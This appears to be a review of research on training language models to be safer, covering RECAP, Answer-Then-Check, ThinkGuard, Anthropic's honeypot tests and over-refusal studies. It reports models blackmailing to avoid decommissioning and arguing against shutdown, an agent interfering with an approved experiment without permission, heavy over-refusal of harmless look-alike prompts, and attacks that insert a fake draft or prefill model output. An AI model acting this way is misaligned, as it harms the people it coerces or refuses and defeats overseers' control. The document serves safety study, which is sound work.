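Suppose the inserted reasoning contains a plan to recommend VeryEasyHack. The model abandons the plan in four attempts, which receive a reward of 1, and follows it in twelve, which receive 0. Subtracting the mean reward (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each recovery a weight of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The optimiser therefore makes recoveries more likely, although the reward contains no information about why the plan was bad.

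The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. All the trained versions used the same 5,000 prompts, 3,000 of which were mathematics. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Training | Safety, plain requests | Safety, flawed reasoning inserted | Safety, WildJailbreak | XSTest helpfulness | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
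| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 |

RECAP's advantage on inserted reasoning is unsurprising, since it trains for that. The WildJailbreak result is more impressive because the team inserted no reasoning during that test. Ordinary reinforcement learning did barely better than SFT there, so most of RECAP's lead must come from the flawed starts rather than reinforcement learning itself. The helpfulness score also rules out more frequent refusals as the explanation. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, RECAP raised the WildJailbreak score from 77.6 to 91.7 and tied with ordinary reinforcement learning on XSTest.

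Peng and colleagues tested whether the flaws mattered by inserting safe reasoning after harmful requests instead. The resulting model did worse than one trained with nothing inserted, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the safe reasoning. Inserting flawed reasoning after every harmful request also worked less well than inserting it after only some, because the model got too little practice at starting safely on its own.

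So a model can learn from faults without being given written critiques. The reward led it to write its own objections, which a developer using SFT would have had to supply. In one example, the model starts to reason about how someone would build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, then asks why anyone would want to do this and notes that it seems illegal. On WildJailbreak, again with nothing inserted, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74% of cases, compared with 44% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

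This weakens the case that written reasons are necessary, but it doesn't show how SFT could do without them. Training a model by imitation to recover from a bad plan requires somebody to write the recovery, and a good recovery would probably include a critique. The team didn't test this kind of training, so it is unclear whether supplied critiques would have worked better or worse than the model's own.

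### Critiques for a separate safety classifier

Answer-Then-Check depends on the model recognising a harmful draft. A separate classifier makes it easier to test whether critiques improve recognition, because refusing more often can't raise its score. In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on requests and responses from BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels. Given the correct labels, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote critiques explaining them. ThinkGuard learned to write the label and then the critique, while the baseline learned only the labels.

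The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. On several tests, the classifiers also had to name the right kind of harm.

| Training | BeaverTails | Toxic Chat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama Guard 3) | 64.5 | 43.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 |
| Labels only | 83.7 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
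| Labels and critiques | 82.3 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 |

On BeaverTails itself, critiques raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.2% but slightly lowered the F1 score. They helped considerably on two of the three other datasets and made no real difference on the last. Critiques may therefore be most useful on unfamiliar material, which would make sense if they show the model what to look for and not only what the answer is.

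Wen and colleagues emphasise a 16-point gain in accuracy on BeaverTails over the original Llama Guard 3, but training on labels alone produced 14 of those points. Labels might also account for much of Alpaca's gain in recognition after mistake analysis, because the comparison model, trained on good answers, had never trained on verdicts.

ThinkGuard was more accurate when it wrote the label before the critique (81.2%) than after it (78.1%), which agrees with the earlier result from SAFETY-J. A developer can therefore stop the output after the label and keep the benefit without generating the explanation. In Answer-Then-Check, the model has to write the check before it decides. The two results are compatible because a classifier already has the response to judge, while a model facing a disguised request may need to write something before it can recognise the harm. But ThinkGuard doesn't write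 answers to users, so its results don't show whether better recognition leads to safer answers.

### Longer replies and unsafe drafts

Because the model drafts and checks every answer, Answer-Then-Check produced longer outputs even on MATH-500, where no safety check was needed. Llama's average output rose from 834 to 1,124 tokens and Qwen's from 550 to 911. Outputs became shorter on harmful requests, because a draft and a refusal take fewer tokens than a full harmful answer.

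Cao and colleagues added 1,000 examples with direct answers so that the model would skip the check when it seemed unnecessary, rather than lengthen its answers to ordinary questions. Output on MATH-500 then returned to about its original length. But the model now has to decide from the request alone whether to check, and it might misjudge a disguised request. Attack success on the PAIR prompts rose from 10% to 14%, though a difference of that size could be chance.

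The drafts are a more serious problem. On plain harmful requests, they scored 0.62 for safety on a scale where 1 is completely safe, even though the final answers were almost always safe. A provider can hide the draft from users by deleting everything before the marker that ends the check, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can read it all. The dataset and training recipe are suited to models that people run themselves. A draft is a summary of a few sentences, so it is less useful to an attacker than full instructions, but for some requests the main idea may be enough.

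The check can also fail. The model wrote a harmful draft and then approved it for 8% of the PAIR prompts, which could account for most of that attack's successes. An attacker might also try to prevent a proper check. The team tested this by adding a fake, empty draft to the end of the user's prompt, which raised attack success on the PAIR prompts from 10% to 22% but had little effect on other attacks. They suggest rejecting any prompt that contains the special markers, but that wouldn't stop someone who can write the beginning of the model's output. Peng and colleagues point out that many open models and some commercial services allow users to do this.

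Training on harmful drafts evidently did not make the final answers more harmful, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues may help to explain why. They found that safe-looking answers from DeepSeek-R1 made poor training data, and they sorted the faults in its reasoning into types, including harmful detail and wavering. Wavering reasoning might contain both a refusal to give a bomb recipe and deliberation about whether to play the character that the jailbreak asked for. Attack success was about 45% when they removed every fault except wavering, and fell to 21% when they removed that too. Few examples with harmful detail had survived an earlier filter, so the experiment doesn't show that such detail is harmless. But it suggests that training a model on indecisive reasoning is dangerous, and the checks in Answer-Then-Check end with a firm verdict.

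Reinforcement learning can make the drafts safe. In the version of Answer-Then-Check with the lowest attack success, Cao and colleagues reward the model for both a safe draft and a safe final answer, and they state in the prompt that the draft should be safe. The drafts' average safety score rose from 0.79 to 0.995 over four kinds of prompt, so a provider could probably show them to users. But a model that writes a safe draft has no harmful answer to criticise. This version's 0.7% attack success is therefore a good result for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that models become safer by criticising bad drafts.

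## 2026: good answers that state their reasons

A good answer can explain what is wrong with the alternatives. A reply to the wifi request could decline, explain that the network belongs to somebody else and breaking in would invade their privacy, and suggest asking the neighbour for the password. The model is then trained to produce the reasons as well as the refusal, and the training text contains no harmful answer.

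Training on good answers that state their reasons has two advantages over training on critiques. The model practises answering directly, and it doesn't learn to write a harmful draft first, which Answer-Then-Check teaches it to do. If explained good answers work as well as critiques, developers have little reason to train on bad answers.

### Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4

The best evidence for this approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving as agents. In one test, a model reads in a company's emails that a man called Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. The blackmail rate was as high as 96% for Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, also titled *Teaching Claude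 why*.

The team calls such tests honeypots. Each gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The main results are averages over three honeypots, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time.

The team first tried training on scenarios very similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, and a judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. Although these were nearly ideal conditions for fine-tuning on good answers, the training lowered the rate only to 15%.

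Next, the team generated answers with an added instruction in the system prompt and removed that instruction before training, as Chen and colleagues had done with their hint. The best instruction described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to humans. The judge again kept only transcripts of good conduct. These answers contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

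The third dataset, called difficult advice, is much less like the test. The user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, while Claude only gives advice.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
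| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on difficult advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. This result matters more than the honeypot score, because a model can learn to pass one kind of test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

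### Why 10,000 good examples did so little

Filtering may remove a harmful action from training text but leave other features that go with it. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent using software tools. In some records, the agent did something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. After training, the model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of a separate test, up from 4.6% before. When Dixit used a model to delete every harmful step from the records before training, the rate was 24.6%. It was 15.5% after training on records that were harmless from the start.

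The parallel is loose because Dixit's records came from a model told to include harmful acts, while Anthropic's came from Claude acting normally. Dixit also measured leaking with a single prompt. But the result shows that a transcript without bad conduct is not necessarily a good example. Kutasov and colleagues' transcripts might have had a similar weakness if Claude declined to cheat without thinking much about it.

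In one such example from the appendix, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats has the chance to sabotage a rival system. It weighs the rival's safety record at length, then says briefly that it won't take part in sabotage because that would compromise its integrity. In the matching example with the special instruction, the AI lists its ethical obligations, notes that changing the data would be falsification, and decides to raise its objection through proper channels.

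So the 15% model had also trained on some reasons, and the comparison is between less and more ethical reasoning. Besides increasing the amount of reasoning, the instruction told Claude which values to hold, including openness and deference to humans, which the honeypots test. The fall from 15% to 3% could therefore come from better reasons, more cautious conduct, or both. The team writes in a heading that the reasons "matter more than the actions", which seems plausible, but this comparison can't establish it.

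### A critique that nobody trains on

The team built the difficult-advice data in six steps:

1. They divide Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, into short sections.
2. They generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Claude drafts the user's message.
4. Claude reviews the draft and improves it.
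5. A model answers, under an instruction that encourages responses in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reviews the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

Without step 4, the misaligned rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. Without step 6, it was 19%, barely better than no training. The answers from step 5 were already good, and were written under an instruction to follow the constitution. Such an instruction had been enough on the near-copies, but with data so unlike the test, nearly all of the benefit came from the rewriting.

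Step 6 is a form of the critique and revision in Constitutional AI. Kutasov and colleagues do not print its prompt, but they do print one for a similar step in which Claude improves training documents. There they ask Claude to list the problems with the document's alignment and then give the improved version between separate tags. If step 6 works the same way, Claude writes a critique of every draft, and the team discards the critique and trains on the new answer.

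The 19% figure therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. It shows that a critic can make a large difference to the quality of good answers, but the trained model never sees the criticism. The team also did not test whether Claude needs to review a draft before rewriting it. In the 2022 experiments, large models revised about as well without a critique, so most of the improvement might come from the second attempt itself.

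None of the training sets paired faulty answers with critiques, so the experiments cannot show whether that would have worked better or worse. Testing this would take fairly little extra work, because the pipeline already produces a draft, a review and a rewritten answer for every request. Anthropic could train one model on the rewritten answers and another on the reviews, with the drafts as context. However, the drafts would be mediocre rather than harmful, so this would not test critiques of harmful answers.

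### Advice as a kind of critique

Difficult advice is closer to critique training than it first appears. In a transcript the team chose at random, a security architect for a power grid asks about a rule that requires human approval before any defence affecting more than 10% of the network. Attackers exploit the delay, so the architect is considering raising the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number. It points out that the rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and that a higher limit "just means a bigger potential blast radius" if nobody has fixed the cause. It then suggests ways to speed up approval.

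The context contains a user's tempting plan, and the target response explains what is wrong with it and offers something better. Mistake analysis has nearly the same structure, but it criticizes a model's harmful answer instead of a user's idea. Anthropic describes its best methods as teaching Claude "to explain why some actions were better than others". The dataset's success is therefore partly evidence for learning from criticism, although the training never shows Claude a bad answer of its own.

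The trained model's behaviour fits this reading. In the blackmail test, it listed five options, beginning with blackmail, and objected to most of them. It rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of Kyle's privacy, and decided to accept the shutdown. The team had turned extended thinking off in all these datasets, so the model had learned from explanations in visible answers. In the test, it used similar explanations in its reasoning before acting.

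In one variant, the team placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved answers during training, and says that this lowered misalignment further. RECAP similarly gives the model something to resist and trains only on the text that follows.

### How much of the benefit is in the reasons?

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the idea on much smaller models, where they could vary one sentence at a time. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it for things like gift advice to see whether it would box those answers too.

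| Sentence added to the training answers | Non-mathematics answers boxed |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |

The statement made a narrow habit nearly universal, but it is a rule that doesn't explain why anyone should box an answer. A bigger problem for the theory is that an irrelevant sentence produced about 62% of the improvement. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects, and the weakest led to 21.5% boxed answers. De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain the effect. Neither Anthropic's study nor the mistake-analysis experiments included a control with neutral text, so some of their gains might have a similar source.

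The last row shows that a model can learn a behaviour from text about it. Training rewarded only the words around the boxed answer, never the answer, just as critique fine-tuning rewards only the commentary. This probably works because once the model has written that it boxes its answers, it tends to box them. Similarly, a model that opens its reply to the wifi request by saying that the network belongs to someone else will probably go on to decline.

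In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B either on answers that gave weight to animal suffering or on versions that made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. Training on the first kind produced more concern for animals on new questions. This is not very surprising, because the test scored expressions of concern, which the researchers had removed from the second kind.

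Reasons can also strengthen bad behaviour, so developers who train on them need to be confident that they are the right ones. Training on answers that explained at length why the model's continued operation mattered led to more forceful arguments against shutdown than training on answers that gave only practical reasons for keeping the model.

Other work suggests that models trained on explained answers learn some of the answers' content as well as a habit of refusing. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, had a model revise harmful answers under four constitutions, three of them based on major ethical theories, and trained Mistral-7B on the revisions. More than 90% of the original model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Training on revisions about harassment alone, or illegal acts alone, cut harmful answers across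 all categories by at least 56 percentage points. The trained models also differed in which moral statements they endorsed. For example, those trained on consequentialist revisions came to agree more with utilitarian statements and less with rule-based ones. The revisions contained no critiques, but the principles behind the critiques evidently influenced the models.

### Learning the reasons before the examples

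Anthropic also taught models the principles before fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The team therefore trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well.

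Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results are not comparable with those above, whose 22% baseline is an average across three honeypots. None of the stories was about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration explaining why the character acted as it did. The improvement over untreated models persisted through a later stage of reinforcement learning.

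In contrast to mistake analysis, the instructions for writing these documents tell Claude not to quote any AI behaving badly, because models "could learn that this is how they behave". The team's results show that good conduct alone can work, but the team did not test whether including bad conduct along with criticism of it would do harm.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and four co-authors, three of whom also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, uses the same order. The model first trains on synthetic documents related to a specification, a written account of how the model should think and behave. It then trains on example answers that reflect the specification. Many different principles could explain the same good answer, so training on the documents first is meant to make the model more likely to learn the right ones from the examples.

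De la Fuente and Conmy studied a version whose specification is a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less inclined to protect itself. Claude Opus wrote the example answers and their reasoning, and Qwen3-32B was trained on them. The test measured how often Qwen3-32B would let someone die or copy itself out of a company's control.

De la Fuente and Conmy then trained two finished models further on harmless examples unrelated to the philosophy. One had learned only from example answers, and at its worst point it lost 88% of its improvement on the test. The other had trained on the documents first and lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large. It suggests that learning the principles first makes the behaviour more likely to persist through further training, which matters because developers often keep training a model after its safety training.

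The models also did worse on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, apparently because they had trained on text in another model's style. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to general questions recovered most of the loss and kept the improvement in behaviour. Training on those answers afterwards restored the GPQA score but weakened the improvement in behaviour, and using Claude Sonnet's answers did not restore the score. Critique fine-tuning had also damaged a working chat model, so developers should probably mix in the model's own ordinary answers with either method. The problem may have been smaller in Anthropic's experiments, where Claude rewrote answers for another Claude model.

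### What Anthropic's results leave open

Kutasov and colleagues say that these methods do not replace good reinforcement learning and would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They ran their experiments mostly on small and medium-sized Claude models and have no systematic evidence about larger ones. They cannot fully explain why documents work better than conversations for teaching the constitution. Other developers may get different results with different models and training systems.

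They also warn that a perfect score covers only the situations in the tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for failures in new situations and soon found some, which they report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a blackmail rate of zero, interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. The researchers had refined this scenario partly against the same model, so the rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. But the model had evidently not learned a principle general enough to cover this case.

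Another gap is that these tests concern agents facing temptation, not users asking for harmful help. Kutasov and colleagues report neither the success rate of jailbreaks nor the refusal rate for harmless requests. Their instructions do warn Claude, when it reviews documents, that refusing to take part in an ambiguous situation is often the worse choice, but whether explained answers protect against over-refusal is still unknown.

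### What plain good answers can do, and what they cost

Fine-tuning on good answers without added reasons can make models much more resistant to jailbreaks. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) gave two small Llama models 5,000 jailbreak prompts and sampled 64 answers to each prompt. Three classifiers voted on which answers were harmful. A prompt's difficulty is the fraction of its 64 answers that were judged harmful.

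The team kept prompts with at least one harmful and one safe answer, which left about 2,400 for each model. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers and trained on the hardest half. They used the faulty answers only to find prompts on which the model was weak, and never trained the model on those answers or on any explanation of them.

The table shows results on WildJailbreak. Harmless look-alikes are prompts with the role play or elaborate framing of a jailbreak but an innocent request.

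| Training | Attack success, 8B | Look-alikes refused, 8B | Attack success, 3B | Look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half, plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on about 1,200 examples cut attack success to 1–3%, among the lowest rates of any method, but the models had mostly learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. On two test sets, refusals of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Refusals of plain harmless requests also rose, from about 5% to 32–55%.

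Fine-tuning alone did not cause this, since training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusals of look-alikes by at most 10 points. That training also lowered attack success on the 3B model from 20.1% to 11.8%, so the safety examples account for only part of the improvement there.

Gupta and colleagues then alternated the jailbreak prompts with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, using answers in which the model had helped. Refusals of look-alikes fell to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B model, while attack success rose by two to six points. The result is clearly a better model to use, but much of the apparent safety gain is lost. With a random half of the prompts, the 8B model's attack success was only 3.6 points lower than the original's, and its refusal rate on look-alikes was 7.6 points higher. The team writes that attack success on all three safety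 tests stayed well below the original models' rates, but on one of them, WildGuardMix, the 8B model's rate was 2.9% or 4.4%, compared with 3.2% before training.

In the mixed versions, harder prompts led to lower attack success than random prompts, but also to more refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain why refusals spread in this way. A harmful request contains much harmless language, and the loss does not distinguish the words that justify the refusal from the rest. A request for help making a fake testimonial video is also a request for help making a video, so the model may learn to refuse harmless video requests too. In the wifi example, it might learn to refuse any question about getting onto a network.

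To test this, the team had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of it legally. A Llama model without safety training refused 4% of these harmless versions, but after training on refusals alone, it refused all of them.

The usual remedy is to add ordinary harmless examples, and it worked badly. With about 22,000 of them in the training data, the model still refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. With just 248 examples based on the harmless versions, it refused 1%. Refusals on a hard test of alarming but harmless prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. (The team detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these figures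 are approximate.)

An explained refusal might reduce the need for such examples by stating which feature of the request matters. "That network belongs to your neighbour" is a reason the model can learn to predict, and it doesn't apply to a question about the user's own wifi. A critique of the VeryEasyHack answer would do the same. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tried adding reasons. A fair trial would include the same matched harmless examples with both the explained and the unexplained answers. Otherwise, critiques could appear to reduce over-refusal only because the baseline lacked those examples, which are a known and easy remedy.
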